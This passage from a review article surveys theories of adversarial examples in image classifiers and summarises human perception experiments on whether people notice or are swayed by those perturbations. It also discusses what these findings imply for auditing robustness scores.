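In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and ultrasound images (BreastMNIST). They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and let each pixel value change by up to 4 levels.

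Networks trained only on perturbed images with random wrong labels beat chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, their balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was about two points below the 83.68% of an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features.

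They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur, compression and similar damage:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, original | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, original | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

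Ordinarily trained networks were more accurate than adversarially trained ones on clean images but much less accurate on corrupted ones, except on PneumoniaMNIST. On corrupted OctMNIST images, their accuracy was close to that of guessing among four labels. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

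Mouton and colleagues attribute the clean-image advantage to non-robust features, but some of the 12 points lost on PathMNIST could instead reflect too few training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple model of data that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. The relabelling test also used only random targets, so it does not rule out the leakage that Goh described. Mouton and colleagues also assume, without having asked a radiologist, that one would see the altered scans as unchanged but mislabelled.

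### Real information that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that training gives a classifier no reason to favor a dog's ears or tail over another pattern that predicts the label just as well. Their test photographs were unaltered, so whatever the new classifier learned from the mislabelled images must also occur in ordinary ones. On this reading, the classifier makes good use of evidence that people miss, and adversarial examples are a human problem in the sense that the classifier violates a notion of similarity that people chose.

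On this theory, people remain the standard for labels, since the accuracies above all measure agreement with correct labels on clean images. But a reviewer could not reject a decision merely because people can't see the pattern behind it. Ilyas and colleagues add that while models use such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An auditor who wants explanations that are both would have to ask for a differently trained model, which on PathMNIST got about 12 more clean images in every 100 wrong.

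However, a feature can predict the label in a dataset without being evidence about the object. The training and test images usually come from the same collection, so a quirk in how someone gathered them can predict the label in both. (The section on medical imaging gives cases of such shortcuts.) In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features lost most of their usefulness in methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches, while robust features kept theirs. The team concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The collapse on corrupted scans in 2026 is a further reason for caution, though corruption can also hide a real signal.

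### Artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes a third possibility besides signal and noise, the artefact, which is a pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. We can use a lens flare to work out where the light was, for example, even though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner's own example is a forest on his cycling route where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura predicted the forest perfectly but was not a feature of it.

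Non-robust features may be produced by the way a network processes photographs, or they may be real features of the things photographed, like the plumage colours that some birds see and most people cannot. Buckner doesn't claim to know which, and he warns that people cannot tell by looking, because the patterns are inscrutable to them either way.

Human vision is therefore a limited guide to which features matter. Buckner cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, so the features that seem natural to us have been useful in the past. That is some reason to trust them but not a reason to dismiss other features, and Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow the everyday sense of similarity.

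Buckner suggests three alternatives to looking at features: finding out which design choices in a network produce which features, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether intervening on the feature changes anything in the world. An auditor of a scan classifier could try the second by training several kinds of network on scans from several machines. A pattern that only one kind of network uses, or that occurs on only one machine, is suspect. The purpose matters too, since a mark that reveals which scanner took the picture is useless for diagnosis but very useful for tracing a faulty scanner.

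### Ordinary errors close to ordinary images

A third view needs no special features at all. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that classifiers make some mistakes on noisy photographs. For a linear classifier that gets a fraction *μ* of noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise has standard deviation *σ* per value, the distance to the nearest error is

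$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here *d* is an L2 distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a 1% error rate and *σ* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and *d* is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies lie much further out, at about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A 1% error rate on visibly grainy pictures therefore implies an error 24 times closer than the noisy copies, which changes each value by about one level if the change is spread evenly. With 150,528 values, the noisy copies would lie at 38.8, and the nearest error would be 167 times closer. This ratio grows with the square root of *D*, as in the linear argument.

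Real networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured several on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell near the line that the formula predicts. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier with error rate *μ* in the noise, half of the noisy images must lie within the same distance *d* of an error. The theorem doesn't cover clean images or predict which errors a classifier makes.

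On this view, an adversarial example is simply the nearest of the many inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In one case with no adversary, a network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on very noisy photographs but only 10% accurate on the same photographs after JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

Human judgment still determines the correct label, since Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy picture has the same label as the clean one. The auditor's main task is to measure error rates on many kinds of damaged image, with people confirming that the labels still hold. Testing one kind of damage is not enough, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped with noise and blur but cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from about 85% to 55%.

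### More than one cause

These accounts can all be true of the same classifier. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right label. The perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for perturbations from the standard search. He then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. A network trained on his images learned to match their visible content to the wrong labels and got 2.5% of the test photographs right, compared with 23.7% for a network trained with standard perturbations. So only some adversarial examples carry usable information about other images.

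Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares shows how the second kind can arise. He flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. A change of 0.01 per pixel value then made the network misclassify almost every test image. The same network was robust when trained for only one pass through the data.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features. Their case holds if only some do, because fixing ordinary faults would then not remove the problem. That seems right, but it also means that an auditor cannot tell from a successful attack alone which kind of weakness it exposed. Testing whether the attack also works on separately trained models gives some evidence, since perturbations that transfer are more likely to exploit shared features.

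Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can write another function that gives the same values on all natural images but different values on images very close to them. This second function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the data contain nothing new. The relabelling experiment is better evidence than the definition, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework does not capture the idea exactly. Researchers are still proposing other causes, such as superposition (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

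### What theory cannot settle

Each of these arguments depends on an assumption about people that the papers do not test. Ilyas and colleagues assume that people see only the original label in a perturbed image, and Ford and colleagues assume that noise does not change the label. Only experiments with human viewers can check these assumptions, and some have found that people respond weakly to the same patterns that influence networks. If so, it is too simple to describe non-robust features as invisible to people.

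Theory also cannot determine whether a classifier should be allowed to rely on a pattern that its users cannot see. In a factory that photographs identical parts under fixed lighting, the more accurate network may be the better choice even if nobody can say what it responds to. A hospital that expects new scanners may prefer the network that scores 12 points lower on clean images but holds up better on damaged ones. Mouton and colleagues leave open which of the two networks a doctor would choose.

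## Experiments on whether people notice the changes and still give the same label

The theories above assume both that a person looking at a perturbed image of a dog sees no real change and that they still say "dog". Researchers test the first assumption with detection experiments, in which people say whether an image looks altered, and the second with labelling experiments, in which people say what it shows.

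Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, make the same distinction with two sets of attacks. The first contains every alteration of a natural image that a person cannot perceive, and the second contains every image that a classifier puts in one class and people put in another. The vase photograph with a bright sticker on it is outside the first set because anyone can see the sticker, but it is in the second if the classifier now labels it "cat". Nobody can compute the first set exactly, because that would require a true measure of how different two images look and a threshold below which they look identical, which may vary from image to image. Experimenters therefore ask people whether they can see the changes.

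### Same or different

In a same-or-different test, participants see two images and say whether they are identical. Some pairs must be identical, because otherwise a person who always answers "different" would get a perfect score.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition pathway, and searched for small image perturbations that changed the neurons' responses. They then tested whether 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk could see these perturbations. Each trial showed two images for 100 milliseconds each, separated by a grey screen for 100 milliseconds. Each perturbed image had four trials: perturbed then original, original then perturbed, perturbed twice, and original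 twice. Half of these trials showed identical images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every tenth trial showed two entirely different photographs, and people got 97.4% of these right, so they were paying attention.

With an L2 budget of 1, people were right 51% of the time. In a balanced test like this one,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2},$$

where *h* is the share of altered pairs that people call different and *f* is the share of identical pairs that they call different. An accuracy of 51% means that *h* was only two points higher than *f*. The perturbation was tiny, at about two-thirds of a level per value if spread evenly, and smaller in L2 than turning one pixel from black to white.

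The monkey neurons did respond to changes of this size. With a budget slightly above 2.5, a recording site responded to pictures from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its favourites. A visual system may therefore register changes that the viewer doesn't report, though this evidence combines monkey neurons with human reports. The 51% also applies only to perturbations aimed at neurons and shown for a tenth of a second.

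### How visibility grows with the budget

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several sizes of perturbations aimed at classifiers. Their participants, also on Mechanical Turk, saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and called 4.1% of the identical pairs different. The table shows the share of altered pairs that they called different.

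| Alteration | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget of 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 budget of 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 (values from 0 to 1) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Spatial distortion, which moves pixels slightly | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring, which replaces each colour with a nearby one | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Some of these answers are false alarms. Suppose people really see the change in a share *t* of the pairs, and call the rest different as often as they do identical pairs. Then *h* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*f*, which gives

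$$t = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}.$$

With *f* at 4.1%, the L-infinity row becomes about 3%, 7% and 36%. In the measure that Guo and colleagues used, these would be accuracies of 51%, 53% and 67%. So in both studies, people hardly ever noticed the smallest changes.

Changes become visible gradually, so any single threshold is a convention. Psychologists call the smallest change people can detect the just noticeable difference. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest distortion that stays imperceptible under a given viewing condition. The paper also gives the classical approximation, *kX* + Δ, in which the threshold grows in proportion to signal strength *X*, plus a constant Δ that matters for weak signals.

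### Distances that try to imitate a viewer

Running a study for every new attack is expensive, so researchers look for a formula that predicts what people will notice. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares images by their effect on a neural network:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the activations so that their squares sum to 1, and then adjust for the size of the layer.
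3. Join all the results into one long list, *φ*(*x*), for each image.
4. Take the L2 distance between the two lists.

The researchers computed LPIPS distance from the activations of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated closely with how often people noticed the attack (*r* = 0.94). Pixel L2 distance correlated less closely than LPIPS did, even when the LPIPS network was untrained.

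This makes LPIPS useful for comparing kinds of alteration, for example to find a recolouring about as visible as a given pixel perturbation. But the correlation is between averages, so it does not establish that LPIPS can predict whether a person will notice the change in a particular photograph.

LPIPS is also less reliable as a limit on an attacker. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search for errors within a fixed LPIPS distance. At the same limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the pairs from one attack different and 27% from the other. The limit therefore did not fix how visible the changes were, perhaps because one search used more of its allowance. A more noticeable attack is not necessarily a stronger one. The more visible LPIPS attack succeeded 98.4% of the time against a classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks. People noticed the L-infinity attack at 8 levels more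 often, in 39% of pairs, but it succeeded only 55.7% of the time against a classifier trained to resist it.

### One image at a time

Reviewers usually see one image rather than a pair. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this case alongside a new training method in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 bird images, 224 pixels a side. The set contained five versions of ten photographs, one unaltered and four altered with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Participants first saw one obvious and one faint example of a perturbation.

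People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they noticed more than half of the changes at 4 levels and over 80% at 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small changes are the greater danger when a human operator monitors a model, because the operator could catch larger ones.

These rates may overstate how well people notice the changes. Four out of five images were altered, so a participant who always answered "altered" would have been right about 80% of the time. If participants called, say, 30% of the unaltered photographs altered, the correction above would reduce a rate of 80% to about 71%. Participants also saw several versions of the same bird, so they could compare them. A reviewer checking ordinary photographs, few of which are altered, would have less reason to suspect any of them.

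### Why the answers differ

At 8 levels, people noticed 39% of the alterations in one study and over 80% in the other, even though the second group did not see the images in pairs. The studies differed in several ways, so we cannot say which difference caused the gap.

The display is one possibility. Guo and colleagues estimated that their images spanned about 8 degrees of the visual field, but had to assume typical monitors and viewing distances.

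Whether people notice the changes also depends on how they compare the images. If a blank screen separates two images, viewers have to remember the first one, but if the images are side by side, they can look back and forth at the same spot. Viewers who see only one image have to know what an unaltered photograph looks like, and examples of typical perturbation patterns help. The participants in the bird study had such examples.

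The kind of attack also matters, as the table shows. The same attack with the same budget can produce different patterns against different networks. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked classifiers that they had trained to resist each attack, so their rates may not hold for ordinary classifiers.

How visible a change is also depends on where in the picture it falls. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020), using 80 ImageNet photographs and 35 participants. They altered each photograph with two separate attacks, each strong enough to make a network give a wrong label with 99% certainty. One attack changed the whole picture, and the other changed only busy regions, identified by how much the grey values varied around each pixel. Participants saw each altered photograph next to the original for five seconds and called the pair identical much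 more often when the change was in busy regions. Göpfert and colleagues point out that confining an attack to part of a picture generally means changing those pixels more. The better-hidden attack could therefore be the larger one when measured by L-infinity.

### Whether the label still holds

Detection experiments show whether people notice a change, but not whether it alters the label they give. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label the altered images. Their classifier set a new record for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and was 93.68% accurate on the 10,000 unaltered test images. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduced its accuracy to 73.71% with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels, so the classifier mislabeled 2,629 images.

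Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or higher. They then labelled the original versions. GPT-4 labelled the altered images as a fourth judge. The three team members were on average 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, and each was at least 21% less accurate.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the average person would get 90.46% of the full altered test set right, and so would mislabel about 10%. To reach this figure, they assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 altered images that the classifier got right, which nobody showed them. The estimate is therefore an upper limit. Adding the average number that people got right among the other images gives

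$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%.$$

People mislabelled 954 images on average. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the originals correctly and got about 300 wrong. The alterations would then account for roughly 650 of the 954 errors, or 6.5% of the test set.

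The search attacked the classifier, not the people, so the 90.46% also doesn't measure how robust people are. For the same reason, Bartoldson and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-4's results (44.12% on the 2,629 images) that it was more robust than their classifier.

### Images that have really changed

Bartoldson and colleagues call an altered image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows the labelled class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

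The rule guards against lucky guesses. If four judges guessed at random among ten labels, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, but the chance that at least two would be right is only about 5%. Real guesses are not random, since a vague four-legged shape leads people to guess "deer" or "horse", so some invalid images may still have passed. The rule may also count a picture as invalid when the original was already unclear, because it does not require people to have recognised the original.

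In about 280 of the invalid images (39%), the classifier and a majority of the people gave the same wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. In one deceptive example, a photograph labeled "horse" looked like a dog after the attack. Someone who sees a deceptive image on its own may have no reason to suspect that it was altered.

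This result comes from three colleagues who knew the dataset and knew that the images were perturbed, so a larger, independent group might judge the images differently. It also covers only very small images and one strong classifier. Attacks on classifiers trained to resist them tend to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary classifiers, as the next section describes. If so, invalid images become more common as classifiers get better at resisting attacks, and older results on weaker models understate the problem.

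### What this does to a robustness score

The usual score counts every changed label as the classifier's error. Removing the invalid images from the test set gives

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%,$$

a gain of 5.78 points without any change to the classifier. An auditor could instead accept the classifier's answer on the deceptive images, where most people agreed with it, and remove only the ambiguous ones. That gives about 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

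The corrected score does not bring the classifier closer to people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the valid images at 96.46%, which is 17.0 points above the classifier, compared with a gap of 16.8 points on the full set. They argue that networks are closer to human level than the benchmark suggests, but this depends on replacing an assumed human score of 100% with one of about 90%.

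The correction also covers only the images counted as classifier failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invalid too, if the classifier kept the original label on a picture that people would now call something else. If there were 200 such images, the score would be 7,171 out of 9,073, or 79.0%. The difference is small, but the usual test counts these errors as successes.

### Using people to check a budget

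Keeping changes within a fixed budget does not ensure that a picture looks unchanged to people. A budget of 8 levels, which Bunzel's 2026 comparison still uses for CIFAR-10, produced hundreds of pictures that people could no longer label correctly. On larger photographs, people noticed changes of this size in two-fifths to over four-fifths of cases. Auditors should therefore treat the budget as a description of the attack and measure its effect on viewers separately.

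Auditors can measure how visible the changes are by running a detection test on the reviewers' own screens, mixing in unaltered images at a realistic rate, and reporting false alarms alongside detections. LPIPS can help choose which alterations to test, but it can't replace the test.

People should label the altered images without the original or the model's answer in view, since either could influence them. They should also label the originals, to separate pictures that the attack spoiled from pictures that were never clear, and a sample of images the model labeled correctly. These steps are needed to distinguish a model's error from an image that has really changed.

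Bartoldson and colleagues needed 5,258 labels from each of three people to check one classifier. Another classifier would need new labels, because an attack produces different images for each one. But labeling a random sample may be enough to estimate a score. If an auditor had four judges check 400 of the 2,629 failures and they found the same share of invalid images, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 4 percentage points, which would put the corrected score between about 78.6% and 80.4%.

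The same check is useful for training data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in adversarial training can also produce invalid images. In their example, a test picture of a horse altered with this attack could pass for either a horse or a dog.

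## Experiments on whether the changes sway people as they sway models

A person who still calls the perturbed photograph a vase may find it slightly more cat-like than the original. If so, the perturbation pushes people and the classifier in the same direction, though it affects people much less. Asking people to name the object cannot detect this, because the evidence for "vase" is so strong that a small lean towards "cat" never changes the answer. Researchers therefore use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the offered answers, so the rate expected from guessing is known.

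### How a forced choice reveals a lean

Suppose a picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for each label, and each amount varies randomly and independently from one look to the next with standard deviation *σ*. In the vase photograph, the evidence for "vase" exceeds the evidence for "cat" by 5*σ* on average, and the perturbation adds 0.07*σ* to the evidence for "cat". A viewer who has to name the object says "cat" only when random variation makes the evidence for "cat" exceed the evidence for "vase". The probability of this is Φ(−5/√2) for the original photograph and Φ(−4.93/√2) for the perturbed one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both are about 2 in 10,000, so no practical experiment would detect the difference.

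Now suppose the viewer sees both versions side by side and has to say which looks more like a cat. Both contain the same vase, so the vase no longer helps to decide. Only the evidence for "cat" matters, and it differs between the two versions by *δ* = 0.07*σ* on average. The viewer picks the perturbed version with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi(0.05) \approx 52\%.$$

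Even this takes many trials to establish. If everyone guesses, the share of choices for the perturbed version has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of choices. A share of 52% is therefore two standard errors above chance only after 2,500 choices.

In a forced-choice experiment, a participant who sees nothing like a cat in either picture still has to pick one, so the pick does not mean that the person sees a cat. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about which answers the experimenter offers, because the result depends on them too.

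### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

In their 2018 experiment with 38 people, Elsayed and colleagues showed each photograph for about 63 milliseconds because people then make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which leaves room for a small effect to appear. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph, for 20 milliseconds each, to limit further processing. In a session, the participant sorted pictures into one pair of categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage) by pressing one of two buttons. The pictures were of four kinds:

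- an unaltered photograph
- a photograph with a perturbation of 32 levels that makes classifiers give the other category of the pair
- the same photograph with that perturbation flipped upside down
- a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, with a perturbation of 40 levels towards one of the two categories

The flipped perturbation is the control because it is as large and as grainy as the intended one but no longer lines up with the object's edges. The researchers tested both kinds on two classifiers they had not used to make the perturbations. The intended ones succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the classifiers' answers. If people make more mistakes with the intended perturbation than with the flipped one, graininess alone cannot explain the difference.

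People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with the intended perturbation for 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. When neither answer was right, people chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs, though the bias was reliable only when they answered quickly.

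Veerabadran and colleagues report these data again as the first of five experiments in their 2023 paper, and credit the earlier publication in their data statement. The two papers are therefore one piece of evidence for this effect.

A perturbation of 32 levels is easy to see, and it might cover up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. The flipped control does not rule this out, because it would not cover those parts. Veerabadran and colleagues checked by giving 50 other people unlimited time on the cat and dog pictures. These participants got 13.5% wrong with the intended perturbation and 8.9% wrong with the flipped one, and the team accepts that covering up may explain some of the original effect. It cannot easily explain the effect on the airplane pictures, which had no cat or dog to cover.

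The check also qualifies a 2018 claim by Elsayed and colleagues that their pictures generally did not fool people who had time to look. They titled the final version of their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The difference shrank for a reviewer without a time limit, but it did not vanish.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had made purely to fool networks. Many were "fooling" images, meaning patterns that show no object but a network labels with confidence. AlexNet, for example, labels an orange-yellow blob "bagel". Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had looked at the pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. In most of the eight experiments, a separate group of 200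 people took part online.

When participants chose between the machine's label and one drawn at random from the other images, 98% of them picked the machine's label more often than not. The task was harder when the alternative was the machine's second choice, since "pretzel" also suits an orange-yellow blob, but 91% still beat chance. In another version, the researchers left out the story about the machine, showed 48 labels and asked "What is this?", and the results hardly changed.

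Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and computed a different figure, the average share of images on which a participant's answer matched the machine's. The table shows both figures.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
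| Fooling patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 other digits to choose from | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
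| Computer-rendered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two columns can differ so much because a participant needs very few matches to count as above chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser matches the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would count 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine. The real participants matched it on about 5 of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

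Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, defended in the published reviews his choice to count how many people beat chance. He argued that if someone claims a diet is totally ineffective, it is fair to reply that 95% of dieters lost some weight, however little. He and Zhou were answering an earlier paper that called the fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and 90% of people beating chance does refute "totally". But an auditor needs to know how often a human reviewer will be right about a given picture, and the average is a better figure for that.

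### Educated guesses

The averages also hide large differences between images. When participants chose from 48 labels, they did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. They did very well on a few, including one that looks like a chain-link fence. On average, the machine's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice, but it was among the top five for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance.

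Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels based on a colour or a curve. In their first experiment, they offered people four labels for each of ten patterns. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw it with three labels that the researchers picked because they shared a visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they shared a feature with the pattern. Chance would give 25%. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

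This is good evidence that the patterns narrow people's choice of label but do not determine it. The 28.5% is not the true level of agreement any more than the 74% is, because the researchers chose the rival labels by eye. A rival that resembles the pattern more than the machine's label does will lower agreement, in principle to well below chance.

Their other experiments varied the images:

- They asked 100 people which of five fooling images for each category looked most and least like it. A new group agreed with the machine well above chance on the "most like" images and well below chance on the "least like" ones, although the network was equally confident about both.
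- Agreement was about 26% on fooling images made for ImageNet networks, where chance was 10%. It was close to chance on images made for networks that read handwritten digits.
- They made their own static-like images to fool AlexNet and the newer ResNet-18. People were at chance on these, and no single image did better.
- They selected 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Agreement was above chance with random rivals and slightly below it with close ones.

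The last result bears on Zhou and Firestone's earlier conjecture that people will tend to find that an attack's images resemble the target if the attack produces visible noise, works across viewing conditions and models, and is aimed at a system with human-level accuracy. Images that fool nine networks out of ten nearly meet these conditions. People still did not prefer the network's label to a similar-looking one, so any resemblance they see is loose.

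Zhou and Firestone argue that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as when a cloud looks like a dog. Neither a classifier nor a participant in a forced-choice task can express this distinction, so agreement between them does not show that anyone mistook the pattern for the object.

Zhou and Firestone also suggest that people might spot what a machine will misread in real situations, because these limit the possible answers, as with an altered number on a speed-limit sign. The altered digits are closest to this case, but average agreement on them was 16%, against 11.1% by chance, which would be little help to someone checking road signs.

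### Two versions of the same photograph

The best-known perturbations are faint changes spread over a whole photograph, like the one that makes the vase a "cat". Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect the target in such pictures even under forced choice. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in 2023 with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, far below the 32 levels of the earlier experiment. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and picked the one that looked more like a named category. They compared three kinds of pair:

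1. A photograph of a cat, altered to look more cat-like to networks in one version and less cat-like in the other (389 people).
2. A photograph of something else, altered towards "cat" in one version. The other version had the same perturbation flipped left to right (396 people).
3. A photograph of something else, altered towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others (389 people).

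The designs make up for one another's weaknesses. In the cat photographs, an alteration might make the picture more cat-like just by sharpening it. Flipping the perturbation controls for its size and texture, but people might still choose the more distorted picture, and a separate test found that the unflipped versions did look more distorted. The team also reports, however, that perceived distortion did not drive the choices. In the cat-or-truck pairs, a person who always picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and score exactly 50%. The weakness of this design is its odd question, since neither picture shows a cat.

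In all three designs, people's choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted. Averaged over the budgets, they picked the predicted version 53–55% of the time for the cat photographs and 55–57% of the time for each of the others (95% confidence intervals). This bias grew with the budget but was already present at 2 levels. In the cat-or-truck design, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at that budget, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

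In the formula above, 52% corresponds to a difference in evidence of 0.07*σ* and 85.3% to one of 1.48*σ*. The perturbation moved the network about 20 times as far as it moved people, relative to the noise in each one's decisions. Some participants will have been inattentive on some trials, which pulls the figure for people towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues think this was a minor factor, and they had already excluded anyone who failed the trials with an obvious answer.

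The team also showed people one altered picture at a time and asked them to choose its category. People made few errors, even at 16 levels. So the same perturbation that shifts people's side-by-side choices by a few points barely changes how they categorize a single picture, as the calculation predicts.

The cat-or-truck experiment and the others in the 2023 study all paired an animal with a manufactured object. The other pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, and elephant and clock. A person could get these right more often than not by responding to something coarse, such as a hint of straight edges. Dujmović's results with closely related answer choices show how much this can matter, but nobody in the 2023 study had to choose between a version altered towards "dog" and one altered towards "wolf".

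The team's last experiment also suggests that edges matter. It compared perturbations made with convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, and with self-attention networks, which relate distant patches to one another. Participants more often judged the self-attention version to be closer to the target category. Its perturbations followed the photograph's edges more closely, and the difference in edge strength correlated weakly with people's choices (rank correlation 0.16). Because perturbations from both kinds of network swayed people, Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that people and networks both pick up, rather than to a close likeness between a network's design and the brain.

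### Perturbations from classifiers trained to resist attack

All these perturbations came from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks instead and got a much larger effect. The 119 online participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern after it, and then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers used easy trials with a blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person answered without paying attention, and adjusted the results for it.

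The experiment used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Perturbations generated from the version trained at 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at an L2 budget of 30. Those generated from the ordinary version had almost no effect at the same budget.

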